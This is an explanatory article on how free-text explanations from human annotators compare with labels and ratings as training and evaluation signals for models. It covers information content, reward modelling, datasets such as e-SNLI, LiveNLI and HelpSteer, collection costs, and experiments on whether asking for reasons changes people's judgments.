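# Human-written explanations as a training and evaluation signal: what they add to labels and ratings

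## What does a label record, and what does it leave out?

A human-written explanation is a person's free-text account of why they judged something as they did. In machine learning, that person is an annotator, who may be a crowdworker, a student or a subject expert, and they usually judge a piece of text or an AI system's answer. Most annotators never write an explanation and instead give a label, which is a choice from a fixed set of options. Developers use the labels to train models and measure how well they perform.

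Some projects collect explanations as well as labels. In 2007 Zaidan and colleagues had annotators mark the passages behind each label and trained better classifiers on the same number of documents, according to *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations* (Hartmann and Sonntag, 2022). In *Teach Me to Explain* (2021), Wiegreffe and Marasović counted 65 datasets of textual explanations. In 2024 the chip company NVIDIA released what it believed to be the first open, general-purpose collection of human-written reasons for preferring one chatbot answer to another, described in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024).

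### Five ways to record one judgment

In *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments* (Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues, 2023), eight crowdworkers judged how well language models answered questions about news articles. One article covered the unrest in Cairo after the army removed President Mohamed Morsi, and the question was whether he had many supporters. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 answered yes, citing a raid on his supporters' camp and the presence of "tens of thousands of anti-Morsi demonstrators" in Tahrir Square. The size of that crowd doesn't show how many supporters he had.

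The table shows five forms a judgment of this answer can take. The ratings and the paraphrased explanation come from two of the crowdworkers. The other rows are illustrations.

| Form | What the annotator leaves |
|---|---|
| Category | "Incorrect", out of correct and incorrect |
| Ordinal rating (ordered options with no fixed distance between them) | "Missing all" from one worker and "missing major" from another, on a four-point scale of completeness |
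| Pairwise preference | "The other answer is better", given a second answer to compare |
| Excerpt rationale | The words "anti-Morsi demonstrators", marked in the answer |
| Explanation | The answer covers demonstrators against Morsi, and gives no number for his supporters |

The top three rows are all labels, which real projects extend in various ways. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), Wang, Zeng and colleagues collected more than 40,000 comparisons in which annotators could call either answer slightly better, better or much better, or say that neither was valid. Each annotator also had to justify the choice in 10 to 50 words.

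An excerpt rationale only marks evidence in the input. Wiegreffe and Marasović give an example from natural language inference, a task in which annotators decide whether a second sentence follows from a first (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). In the first sentence a white race dog runs on a track, and in the second it runs around its yard. An annotator can highlight words in both sentences, but neither sentence contains the reason they conflict, which is that "a race track is not usually in someone's yard". Hartmann and Sonntag make the general point that highlights show which parts of the input matter but cannot express world knowledge or causal mechanisms.

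### Same label, different reasons, and the reverse

Labels lose information in two ways, and one item from Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, shows both. The item's first sentence describes an author who began with hunches about what can go wrong in agency management, and about what evidence would support or contradict them. The second sentence claims that the hunches weren't realistic. Two annotators chose contradiction, but for different reasons that the labels don't record. One reasoned that the author had evidence for the hunches, so they were unlikely to be unrealistic. The other reasoned that nobody had stated that the hunches were unrealistic.

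A third annotator, who chose neutral, also relied on what the text leaves out, writing that it gives no information on whether the hunches were plausible. So two annotators noticed the same gap in the text but chose different labels.

When people give the same label for different reasons, anyone who uses the data treats different complaints as one. An answer that two people rate "missing major" may need two separate repairs. One person can also give the same label for different reasons. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) reports that when annotators judged a claim first against a caption and then against the photograph, some kept their label but changed their reason.

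The opposite error occurs when people give the same reason but choose different labels, so that a difference in how they use the scale looks like a disagreement about the answer. In another case from Wadhwa and colleagues, five workers split over whether an answer lacked major or minor information, although several of them named the same omission, some sentences about sherpas who might not return. The Morsi example comes close to this too. Both workers saw that the answer dwelt on his opponents, but one rated it as missing everything and the other as missing something major.

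The statistical framework in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates two sources of a split vote. Annotators can disagree about which label is right, and they can express their beliefs unreliably. When each person gives only one label, the two produce the same data.

### How much a label can hold

Information theory gives a ceiling. If annotators choose option *i* with probability pᵢ, the average information in one label is its entropy:

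H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ bits

A label's entropy is highest when all options are equally likely, and it then equals log₂ of the number of options. A choice between two answers therefore holds at most 1 bit, a rating on a four-point scale at most 2 bits, and a choice among the seven options in HelpSteer3-Preference at most about 2.8 bits.

Real labels carry less information than the maximum because annotators don't use the options equally often. Across all the answers in the Wadhwa study, 18% of the completeness ratings were "missing all", 4% "missing major", 11% "missing minor" and 67% "complete", which is about 1.37 bits per rating. The figure is 1.63 bits for the original davinci, the oldest model in the study, and 0.98 for GPT-4, whose answers were rated "complete" 81% of the time. A fixed scale thus yields less information per rating as answers improve, because most of them get the top rating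 and the scale is too coarse to record the remaining differences between good answers.

Even these figures overstate what a label records about the answer, because some of the variation comes from the annotator. On answers from text-davinci-003, one worker chose "complete" 69% of the time and a stricter one 43%. According to *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026), a theoretical study of pairwise comparisons, the information a label gives about quality grows with the square of the annotator's attention when attention is low, so halving the attention leaves about a quarter of the information. In this analysis, the total information that people attended to limits learning, whatever the number of labels.

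What a label leaves out also depends on its format. For HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators rated each answer on a five-point scale and compared the answers in pairs. Among pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, 45.5% still showed a consistent preference for one answer, so the comparisons captured differences that the ratings missed. However, a preference between two answers doesn't show whether both are good or both are poor.

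The justifications in HelpSteer2-Preference average about 480 characters. At roughly one bit per character for English prose, that is several hundred bits, far more than a label or rating contains. This figure measures how hard it is to guess the exact text, and most of it reflects phrasing, the order of the points and the writer's habits. Much of the rest may repeat the label. In the Wadhwa study, one worker explained a "complete" rating by writing that the answer was correct and complete, and another explained "missing minor" with "Some more detail could have been included." In HelpSteer2-Preference, roughly half of the sentences that stated a preference gave no reason for it, though a reason could follow in later sentences. Length is therefore a poor guide to usefulness, and a better measure has to specify what the explanation is useful for.

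### When an explanation adds information

Take an item X, a label L, an explanation E and some target T that somebody wants to know. The explanation adds information to the label about the target if T can be predicted better from X, L and E together than from X and L alone. In symbols:

added information = H(T | X, L) − H(T | X, L, E)

Here H(T | ...) is the uncertainty about T that remains when the best available predictor is given everything after the bar. Suppose T is the score an expert would give. If a predictor puts probability 0.5 on the true score before seeing the explanation and 0.8 afterwards, the explanation adds log₂(0.8/0.5), or about 0.68 bits, in that one case. The value is negative if the explanation lowers the probability the predictor puts on the true score.

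*REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) scores a free-text rationale by subtracting what a "vacuous" version of it would contribute. A vacuous rationale only combines the question and the answer into a statement. If the question is where to keep mushrooms fresh and the label is "refrigerator", a vacuous rationale is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." Two older metrics, which checked only whether a rationale helped a model guess the label, gave such sentences high scores, while REV gave them low ones.

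Chen and colleagues used the label itself as the target. The definition above leaves the target T open because the choice changes the result. If T is the annotator's own label, L already determines it and no explanation can add anything. If the label is removed from the baseline, the best-scoring explanation is one that reveals the label. *RORA* (2024), a later evaluation method, warns that a bad rationale can score very high by restating the label. A useful target is something not yet known, such as an expert's finer score, the labels that other people would choose, or what a corrected answer should contain.

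An explanation can help with one of these targets and be nearly useless for another. The remark that the Morsi answer covers the wrong demonstrators is very helpful to someone repairing the answer, because "missing all" doesn't convey that. It may be of little help in predicting the next worker's rating, since a second worker noticed much the same fault and chose a different option.

How much an explanation adds also depends on the model. Chen and colleagues measure the information that a particular family of models can use. An annotator's explanation that race tracks are not found in yards may help a small model, but a large model has probably learned this already, so the explanation adds nothing to the item and the label. Hartmann and Sonntag similarly report, from Hase and Bansal's experiments on artificial data, that explanations can improve a model if it infers the relevant hidden information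 better from the input and the explanation together than from the input alone.

### How labels train a model

In supervised learning, a model assigns a probability to each option, and training adjusts the model so that the annotators' label becomes more probable. This suits tasks with a short list of answers. A request for an engaging story has no such list, so developers ask people which of two stories they prefer and fit a reward model to the choices. The reward model gives every answer a single score, r. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

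P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a 50% chance that a person prefers A. A one-point lead for A makes it 73%, and a two-point lead 88%. Training minimizes −log P for the choices people made, which raises the preferred answer's score relative to the other's. A second stage then uses the scores as rewards to train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers. Developers have moved to automatic checks in domains such as mathematics and competitive programming, where a rule can verify the result. Wang, Zeng and colleagues argue that human preferences still matter in domains without such a rule.

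The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding ten points to every answer's score would change nothing, so a score means little by itself. The basic formula also ignores how strongly people preferred one answer to the other. According to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), training on comparisons therefore favors high median performance over high average performance. Some variants do account for the strength of a preference. In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues multiplied the loss by 1, 2 or 3 according to whether the preferred answer was slightly better, better or much better, and got a more accurate reward model.

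Such weights do not recover the reason for a preference. One example in that dataset's annotation guidelines is a request for four actions that increase oxygen emissions, listed with lower-case letters. The worse answer used capitals and recommended exercise, on the theory that faster breathing releases more oxygen. The sample justification mentions both faults, but the label records only that the other answer is "much better". A reward model fitted to the label has to infer from thousands of other pairs whether the capital letters or the false biology deserved the penalty. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) lists the reasons behind a preference among the information that comparisons and rankings omit. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual reward, whether a preference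 label or a pass-or-fail result, as a single bit per attempt.

Developers tend to remove disagreement from the data before training starts. In HelpSteer2-Preference, they dropped the 10% of tasks on which even the three closest annotators were far apart, and the 22% of samples whose average preference rounded to zero. This makes sense for fitting one score per answer, because those labels are unreliable guides to a shared preference, but it also removes many of the pairs on which annotators' reasons might have been most informative. Uneven attention is harder to filter out, because people who carefully compare two nearly equal answers can split 60 to 40, and so can people who barely look at two very different ones. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* proves that when attention varies from one comparison to the next, a Bradley-Terry fit can reverse the true ranking.

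### What people use explanations for

Explanations have three main uses, each with its own target. The most obvious use is training, where the target is the right output on items the model hasn't seen. A developer can give a model explanations as extra supervision for a task or train it to write its own. According to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, language conveys a lot per judgment, but imprecise wording and cultural differences make it hard to build a reward model from language.

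Researchers also use explanations to evaluate models. Wiegreffe and Marasović describe researchers who compare a model's stated reasons with human ones to see how plausible a person would find the model's reasons. Because this comparison evaluates the quality of those reasons, the remark about race tracks and yards is a good standard for comparison even for a model that could learn nothing from it.

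The third use, refining human judgments, is not on Wiegreffe and Marasović's list and involves no new model. Wadhwa and colleagues gave GPT-4 each worker's rating and explanation, along with a scoring guide, and asked for a score from 0 to 100. Their target was the score experts would assign after reading the same rating and explanation, so the explanation improves the record of what the worker thought.

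## How are explanations collected, and what do they cost?

Before annotators start writing, a project's designers decide who writes explanations, when, in what form and how many per item, and whether each explanation covers one answer or compares two. These choices heavily affect what the explanations are useful for, and most of them also change the price.

### Who does the explaining

e-SNLI is the largest set of free-text explanations that Wiegreffe and Marasović list. It builds on SNLI, a collection of about 570,000 sentence pairs, each already with a "correct" label of entailment, neutrality or contradiction. According to *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), Camburu and colleagues recruited 6,325 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them to explain the existing label rather than choose one.

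In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023) had 48 people annotate a total of 122 sentence pairs. Each person chose one or more labels for each pair they were given and explained their choice. The resulting dataset, LiveNLI, has 1,415 explanations, at least ten per pair. An earlier version of the paper, *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanations* (2023), defines an explanation as ecologically valid if the same annotator provides both the label and the explanation.

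In one LiveNLI item, the first sentence says that the original wax models of some river gods are on display in a museum, and the second says that thousands of people come to see them. Five earlier annotators had all chosen neutral. Some of the LiveNLI annotators chose entailment, and one reasoned that museums generally draw crowds. Under e-SNLI's procedure, that person would have been given the label "neutral" and asked to justify it. They could have done so easily, since the text gives no visitor numbers, but the dataset would not have recorded their reason for choosing entailment.

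Asking people to explain someone else's label assumes that they believe the label. Wiegreffe and Marasović argue that if the explainer doesn't believe it, the explanation is at best a hypothesis and at worst a guess. They recommend collecting the label and the explanation from the same person, or at least asking the explainer whether they agree with the label. Disagreement is also a problem in evaluation, because people tend to rate an explanation lower when they reject the label it supports.

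Still, handing out labels makes sense for some purposes. If the aim is to teach a model the standard answer, explanations of other answers may get in the way, and the designers avoid paying for defenses of careless labels. The procedure fails when the aim is to learn how people judge. (Ecological validity guarantees only that the explanation comes from the right person. Whether people know and report their real reasons is a separate matter.)

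Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3*, also had to decide whether the person who finds a fault should fix it. They had one group of annotators write feedback on chatbot answers and a separate group edit the answers to match. Some editors ignored the feedback and made the changes they thought necessary. When the researchers inspected these disagreements, they found that the feedback writers were right much more often, probably because editors who admit a serious fault make more work for themselves.

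### Order and form

Annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference had little guidance on how to write their justifications, and they varied in where they stated which answer was better. About 58% of justifications gave this verdict only in the first sentence, 27% in both the first and the last, and 7% only in the last, while nearly 8% never gave it. The order matters because a model that learns to copy verdict-first text gives its verdict before writing any reasons. Wang and colleagues dropped the justifications without a verdict and split the others into a verdict and an elaboration, so that either can be put first in training.

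For HelpSteer3, the same company fixed the opening in advance. Every explanation of an answer begins "The response is [not / slightly / partially / mostly / perfectly] helpful". The first sentence is in effect a five-point rating in words, and a simple program can separate it from the reasons that follow.

To remove templated explanations from e-SNLI, Camburu and colleagues listed 56 templates they considered uninformative and collected new explanations to replace those that matched. Later analysis found that the dataset's explanations still largely followed 28 patterns tied to the labels, such as "X is another form of Y" for entailment. Wiegreffe and Marasović take this as a sign that some structure is inherent in the task, since there are a limited number of ways to explain why a dog is an animal. They suggest that designers run a pilot study to see how people explain a task, then build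 any patterns into the collection form.

### How many explanations, and of what

Most datasets have one explanation per item. e-SNLI has one for each training pair and three for each validation and test pair. A single reference is risky in a test set because a model that gives a different but equally good reason loses points. Camburu and colleagues found little overlap in wording between explanations of the same test item.

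Jiang and colleagues had ten or more explanations per pair, so they could measure how much each extra one added. The variety of vocabulary levelled off after about five explanations, which they suggest as a balance between diversity and budget. That number seems sensible for capturing varied wording, but the plateau is weaker evidence that five explanations capture the different reasons, since a rare reason can use the same words as a common one.

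The annotators for HelpSteer3 and HelpSteer3-Preference explained both single answers and comparisons. Their guidelines, which Wang and colleagues print in full, ask them to rate each answer on five scales and write 50 to 250 words on its helpfulness without mentioning the other answer. The annotators then choose between the two answers and briefly justify their choice.

An explanation of a single answer can list every fault, including those a competing answer shares. In one HelpSteer3 example, the user typed only "Tourism marriage", and an annotator complained that a bullet point about "unique experiences" was too generic to be worth including. An editor can act on that complaint, but a comparison with a worse answer might have left it out because the fault wouldn't have affected the choice. A comparison does, however, hint at which fault decided the choice.

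| Dataset | Size | Annotators | What the explanation answers | Average length | Agreement on labels (weighted kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | About 570,000 sentence pairs | 6,325 | Why does this pair have this label? | 13 tokens | Label given |
| LiveNLI | 122 sentence pairs | 48 | Why did you choose your label or labels? | 29 tokens | Not the aim |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 7,118 comparisons after filtering | 3 to 5 per comparison | Why is one answer better? | 483 characters | 0.49 before filtering, 0.88 after |
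| HelpSteer3 | 81,642 answers | Over 7,000 | How helpful is this answer, and why? | 438 characters | Filtered for agreement |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 comparisons | Over 6,400 | Why is one answer better? | 215 characters | 0.89 after filtering |

(A token is a word or a piece of one.)

Two other preference datasets put more weight on who the annotators are. For PRISM, released in 2024, Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who held 8,011 live conversations with 21 language models. The participants scored the models' answers on a 100-point scale and wrote open-ended feedback on the conversation as a whole, so each explanation covers more than those in the HelpSteer datasets. Meta's Community Alignment dataset, from 2025, has almost 200,000 comparisons by annotators in five countries, and some of the comparisons include a written reason for the choice.

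### What instructions do to the text

The LiveNLI form required explanations of at least ten words and included instructions to refer to specific parts of the sentences. It also banned three stock phrases and gave a replacement for each. For example, instead of writing "Just because X doesn't mean Y", annotators had to say under what circumstances X does not mean Y. Annotators who found a statement ambiguous had to spell out its possible meanings.

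LiveNLI's explanations are about twice as long as e-SNLI's and use a more varied vocabulary, even when Jiang and colleagues compare only three per item. The instructions can't account for all of the difference. SNLI's sentences describe simple visual scenes, while LiveNLI draws on a collection with more varied language, and annotators had already disagreed about most of the pairs it uses.

The HelpSteer datasets allow a somewhat cleaner comparison. Unlike HelpSteer2-Preference, HelpSteer3-Preference limited justifications to one or two sentences, which cut their average length by 55%. The share of justifications with a word related to correctness fell from 68% to 49%, and the share with a word about length or detail fell from 47% to 31%. Length thus fell proportionally more than mentions of these topics. However, the prompts also differ between the two datasets, and the keyword counts are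 not very reliable. Wang and colleagues had earlier reported only 13% for correctness in HelpSteer2-Preference with the same word list.

Guidelines also influence what annotators write about. Annotators who compared answers containing code were told to check whether the code had enough comments and followed established style. Their justifications mention length or detail 38% of the time, compared with 31% for general prompts, and Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the instructions. So how often annotators mention a criterion may reflect what the designers asked about more than what annotators care about.

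Some rules exist mainly to make the text uniform. HelpSteer3's annotators had to avoid lists, vague statements and first-person phrases such as "I think that". This helps if a model will imitate the text. But people also use "I think" to signal doubt, so a project on disagreement would probably do better to allow it.

### Choosing and checking annotators

Quality control starts with recruitment. For HelpSteer3, the data companies Scale AI and Translated required relevant degrees for science questions, software engineering experience for code, and fluency for tasks in other languages. The annotators came from more than 80 countries and regions, but 85% of those working on general prompts came from the United States, Britain and Canada.

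A large pool of annotators protects against a model learning the habits of a few writers. In CoS-E, a dataset of explanations for commonsense questions, "rivers flow trough [sic] valleys" is given as the explanation for 529 of the 10,962 questions. Wiegreffe and Marasović think one annotator was probably responsible. They also cite e-SNLI as an example of a small pool, averaging 860 explanations per worker. That figure can't be right, because e-SNLI's 6,325 workers would then have written more than five million explanations. *In Crowd Veritas* gives 86, which fits the size of the dataset.

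Many projects catch careless workers with control items, which are questions with an expected answer. Jiang and colleagues planned to use 12 pairs on which all five original annotators had agreed. The plan failed because annotators who chose other labels wrote legitimate explanations for them. Filtering by the expected answer would have removed careful workers along with careless ones. Jiang and colleagues concluded that selecting good workers at the start is the most effective way to reduce noise.

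NVIDIA's teams filtered all three HelpSteer datasets by agreement, keeping the three closest of the three to five judgments per task and dropping widely split tasks. They measured the effect on the preferences with a weighted form of Cohen's kappa:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Weighted kappa counts each disagreement in proportion to its squared distance on the scale, so two people who prefer opposite answers lower the score far more if both say "much better" than if both say "slightly better". A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In HelpSteer2-Preference, kappa was 0.489 for the raw preferences, 0.843 after outliers and widely split tasks were removed, and 0.878 after ties were also removed.

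Much of that rise is close to automatic, because removing people who disagree leaves people who agree. The high kappa for HelpSteer3-Preference therefore shows that the remaining labels are consistent, but it is little evidence of how much annotators agreed before filtering. Kappa here also covers only the labels. The filter removes an explanation if the annotator's score is out of line, however good the reasoning. This may do little harm in the HelpSteer3 data, because Wang and colleagues found that early outliers tended to be mistaken. On ambiguous sentences like LiveNLI's, the same filter would remove much of what the researchers were looking for.

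Some projects use a more expensive check, in which a second group of people rates the explanations and the designers discard the bad ones. Wiegreffe and Marasović suggest having the second group edit the explanations too. Their evidence comes from related tasks. When Bowman and colleagues had annotators edit sentences for an inference dataset instead of writing them from scratch, the results contained fewer of the patterns that let a model guess the label.

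### When the annotator pastes in a model's answer

None of these checks reliably catches an explanation that a chatbot wrote. Such text meets the minimum length, avoids the banned phrases and has no spelling mistakes. It may even be accurate, but it gives reasons generated by a model for a label that a person chose, so it lacks the ecological validity that the designers wanted. Requiring longer and more polished text probably makes annotators more tempted to use a chatbot.

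Crowd workers were often using language models for writing tasks by 2023. That year, Veselovsky and colleagues had Mechanical Turk workers summarize medical abstracts, and estimated from keystroke records and a text classifier that 33% to 46% of them had help from a language model. Summarizing is different from explaining one's own judgment, and models have improved a lot since, so the figure is a reason for caution but can't serve as an estimate for any current dataset.

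HelpSteer3's annotators were allowed to use a search engine to check facts but not to copy AI-generated content. Wang and colleagues report that both data companies took several measures to enforce the ban, but don't describe the measures or say how many violations were found.

### Time and money

Few projects publish what an explanation costs. The table covers three kinds of collection, but the researchers report neither times nor pay for the last. LiveNLI's times are calculated from its pay per item and its hourly wage of $12 to $18.

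| Project | Work per item | Time | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document classification (Zaidan and colleagues) | A label and highlighted passages | Twice as long as a label alone | No figure |
| LiveNLI, one annotator | Labels, highlights and an explanation | 2 to 3 minutes | $0.60 |
| LiveNLI, all annotators | The same, 11.6 times on average | 23 to 35 minutes | About $7 |
| HelpSteer3 and HelpSteer3-Preference, one annotator | Ten ratings, two long explanations, a preference and a short justification | No figure | No figure |

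Zaidan and colleagues timed annotators who highlighted excerpts as rationales. Hartmann and Sonntag suspected that writing free-text explanations takes longer than highlighting, but in 2022 they could find no study comparing the time each takes.

For the HelpSteer3 datasets, Wang and colleagues say that Scale AI sets pay by skill and local living costs and that Translated's active annotators earn at least their local minimum wage, but they give no amounts. They report computing time but no comparable count of annotator hours. Training a standard reward model on all of HelpSteer3-Preference took 30 hours on a machine with eight H100 chips, and training one that writes an analysis before scoring took 3,264 hours.

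The published figures also leave out recruitment, training, the data company's fee, the time spent checking facts, and tasks that annotators open and then skip. Discarded work may be the largest omission. After cleaning, HelpSteer2-Preference had 24,698 justifications, but the version with one representative justification per comparison has only 6,618. Annotators therefore wrote nearly four justifications for each one in that version.

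### What else the money would buy

A developer who pays for explanations gives up the labels that the same money would have bought. Suppose an explained label costs *k* times as much as a plain one. A budget that covers N explained items then covers kN plain labels, and the fair comparison is

N labels with explanations, against kN labels without them.

With Zaidan and colleagues' timing, k is 2, so 1,000 explained documents should be compared with 2,000 labeled ones. The researchers got better results with highlights on the same number of documents, which doesn't show whether the highlights were worth the time. A developer with a fixed budget needs to compare results at equal annotation time. Hartmann and Sonntag also cite a 2020 experiment, by a different Wang and colleagues, that made this comparison, and the models trained with explanations did better.

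A developer could spend the money for explanations on more plain labels instead, and how much explanations must improve on those labels depends on which ones the developer buys. If a model's error shrinks in proportion to N to the power of −0.3, where N is the number of labeled items and the exponent is illustrative, labeling twice as many items cuts the error by about 19%. The developer could instead buy a second label for every item. If annotators' errors are independent, averaging the two ratings reduces their random error by about 29%. This second option is harder for explanations to beat when the aim is an accurate score for each item.

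The value of k varies widely, mainly with how much there is to read. In HelpSteer3-Preference, the conversation and the two answers together average about 6,000 characters, or roughly 1,000 words, which take about four minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Typing the short justification at 40 words a minute adds about one minute, so k is around 1.25. The two longer explanations of the individual answers add almost four more minutes and bring k to more than 2. For a pair of short sentences, which take seconds to read and label, k could easily be 5 or more. These estimates leave out the time people spend thinking and checking facts, but they suggest that a brief reason adds the least time, relative to labeling, when the judgment already takes a lot of reading.

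The equal-budget test applies only when extra labels could serve the same purpose as explanations. Someone who wants to compare a model's stated reasons with human ones needs explanations, however many labels they have. And if items or qualified experts run out before the money does, it may not be possible to buy extra labels.

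## Does asking for reasons change the judgment, and are the reasons accurate?

The equal-budget comparison treats an explained label as a plain label plus text, which is right only if people choose the same label whether or not they have to justify it. Asking for reasons may make people more careful, which would improve the labels even if nobody reads the explanations. It may also lead them to judge by whatever is easiest to put into words, which would make the labels worse. Separately, the explanations may be inaccurate, because people can be wrong about why they made a choice.

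### An experiment that ignored the reasons

The clearest evidence that asking for reasons affects judgments comes from research on web search. For *Why Is That Relevant?* (2016), McDonnell, Lease and colleagues paid Mechanical Turk workers to judge whether web pages were relevant to a search topic, on a four-point scale from "definitely not relevant" to "definitely relevant". Workers gave only a rating in one version of the task, and in another they also copied two or three sentences from the page to support it. The researchers scored only the ratings.

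In a third version, one worker gave a rating and an excerpt, and four others reviewed both and either confirmed or changed the rating. Each version covered the same 700 pages with five judgments per page, for a total of 10,500 judgments across the three versions. Accuracy means agreement with expert judgments from TREC, a long-running program for evaluating search systems. The table gives results from *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2020), a longer account of the same experiment. "Two levels" means relevant or not, and "three levels" also separates relevant pages from highly relevant ones.

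| Version of the task | One worker, two levels | One worker, three levels | Majority of five, two levels | Majority of five, three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating only | 65% | 47% | 84% | 74% |
| Rating and excerpt | 80% | 64% | 92% | 84% |
| Rating and excerpt, filtered by overlap | – | – | 96% | 91% |
| Rating and excerpt, then review | 85% (with one reviewer) | 75% (with one reviewer) | 96% | 93% |

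Asking workers for an excerpt raised accuracy by 15 points on the simpler scale when one worker judged each page. The gain was smaller with five workers per page, presumably because a majority vote already cancels many careless answers.

The excerpts also added very little time for practiced workers. Among those who completed at least 20 tasks, the average settled at 29 seconds per page with an excerpt and 27 without. The time ratio k is therefore about 1.07, compared with 2 for Zaidan and colleagues' annotators, who marked several phrases in each document. At these speeds, a majority vote of three judgments with excerpts takes 87 seconds and is right nearly 90% of the time, while a majority vote of five without excerpts takes 135 seconds and is right 84% of the time. However, workers needed longer to get used to the version with excerpts, and practiced workers made only about half of the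 judgments.

### Using the excerpts as well

The overlap filter in the table is based on the assumption that careful workers tend to find the same passage. For each page, a program compares every pair of excerpts and rounds the highest similarity down to the nearest tenth, so a top score of 0.67 gives a cutoff of 0.6. It then keeps only the workers whose excerpt is at least that similar to someone else's. This raised five-worker accuracy from 92% to 96%, but Kutlu and colleagues note that the same kind of filtering lowered accuracy in their 2018 study. The filter is also poorly suited to studying disagreement, because it discards people who found good evidence elsewhere on the page.

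The review worked partly because an excerpt can reveal a rater's mistake. In one case from the pilot study, a worker rated a page "definitely not relevant" to adopting a dog and supported this with a passage about dogs that needed a new home. The reviewer noticed that the passage supported the opposite rating. In another case, a worker quoted an Australian rescue organization's invitation to view its dogs, and the reviewer lowered the rating by one step because the searcher was probably in the United States.

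McDonnell and colleagues report that reviewers corrected 82% of the first workers' errors and introduced no new ones. That would leave 96% of the pages correct, which matches the figure for one judge and four reviewers. With a single reviewer the accuracy was 85%, so the 82% probably describes the reviewers' combined verdict. (The excerpt could also sway reviewers who would have judged better alone, although that seems to have been rare here.)

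### Why copying a sentence might help

Kutlu and colleagues suggest that requiring an excerpt removes the advantage of cheating. A worker paid per task can click a random rating in a second, but finding a plausible excerpt to support it takes about as much effort as doing the task honestly. Workers may also expect someone to check the excerpt, and some honest workers may read more carefully when they need evidence.

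Effort could explain the results. A statistical method that gives less weight to unreliable workers improved the plain ratings from 84% to 86%, but it didn't improve the ratings collected with excerpts, apparently because requiring excerpts had already screened out some unreliable work.

Both versions paid five cents, so workers who saw the copying as unpaid extra work could have left the excerpt version, and those who stayed may have been more diligent to begin with. In the data that weren't later lost, practiced workers improved from 63% to 78.5% with excerpts and the others from 61.5% to 74.7%, so experience doesn't explain the gain, but diligence still might. In the pilot study, the excerpt version paid ten cents and the plain version five. McDonnell and colleagues report essentially the same trends there, but the double pay could also have attracted better workers. A cleaner experiment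 would assign each worker to one version and record who quit.

These results concern copied excerpts, so they extend to written explanations only by analogy. A program can check that an excerpt comes from the page, but it can't easily check whether someone who wrote "the answer is clear and covers the main points" read the answer. McDonnell and colleagues chose excerpts over free text partly for this reason, since earlier work had found that requiring open-ended comments produced a lot of unhelpful writing that was hard to filter out. The reviewers in the third version explained themselves in their own words and were very accurate, but they had also seen another worker's rating and evidence, so the experiment can't show whether the writing helped.

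### When thinking about reasons makes judgments worse

Writing an explanation, unlike copying an excerpt, requires people to examine their own thinking, which can make their judgments worse. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 college students judge five brands of strawberry jam and compared their preferences with expert ratings. Students who had to analyze the reasons for their feelings agreed less with the experts than the other students did. Wilson and Schooler report that these students changed their minds about the jams and didn't just give more moderate ratings.

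In the second study, 243 students chose college courses. Some analyzed their reasons, some evaluated every attribute of every course, and a control group did neither. Both kinds of introspection led to choices that agreed less with expert opinion than the control group's did. Wilson and Schooler propose that analyzing reasons draws people's attention to criteria that aren't the best ones, which they then use to choose. They suggest that evaluating many attributes makes all the options look more alike, because each has some strengths and weaknesses.

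The standard of comparison is open to question, because a student who prefers a jam that experts rate poorly hasn't made an error in the way that someone who misses the dogs on an adoption page has. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) concede that attitudes people form by thinking about reasons could be better informed and less impulsive, but argue that people left to themselves often form satisfactory preferences, which analysis can then disturb. They expect the largest shifts when people know little about the subject, when their feelings and beliefs conflict, or when a reason against their first reaction happens to come to mind.

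The size of the effect is also uncertain, since the jam study divided only 49 students between its conditions. Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel later based a teaching demonstration on it, but that is much weaker evidence than a large independent replication.

### Which effect should a project expect?

The two lines of research are compatible because their participants had different starting points. Many of the Turk workers were probably paying too little attention, and the evidence they needed was on the page. The students had already tasted the jams and reacted to them, but couldn't easily put their reactions into words.

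A simple model shows how the two effects trade off. Suppose that careless annotators are right half the time on a two-way choice and attentive ones are right with probability a. Asking for reasons reduces the careless share from c₀ to c₁, but it also lowers the accuracy of attentive annotators by d. Then

change in accuracy = (c₀ − c₁)(a − 0.5) − (1 − c₁)d

If a is 0.85 and d is zero, the rise from 65% to 80% in the search experiment corresponds to a fall in careless judgments from 57% to 14%. A fall that large could outweigh some harm from introspection. A project with carefully selected experts might start with only 5% careless judgments. Eliminating them all would add less than two points, so asking for reasons would do net harm if it lowered attentive experts' accuracy by two points or more. These numbers are illustrative, but they suggest that the search result is weak evidence about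 projects that select and check their annotators well.

The effect of asking for reasons also depends on the kind of judgment. An annotator who must explain why a program is wrong will probably run it or trace through it, which should help. Someone who must explain why one joke is funnier than another may judge by length or originality because those are easy to write about. Most requests to chatbots fall between these cases, so asking annotators for reasons could improve their judgments of an answer's facts but worsen their judgments of its tone.

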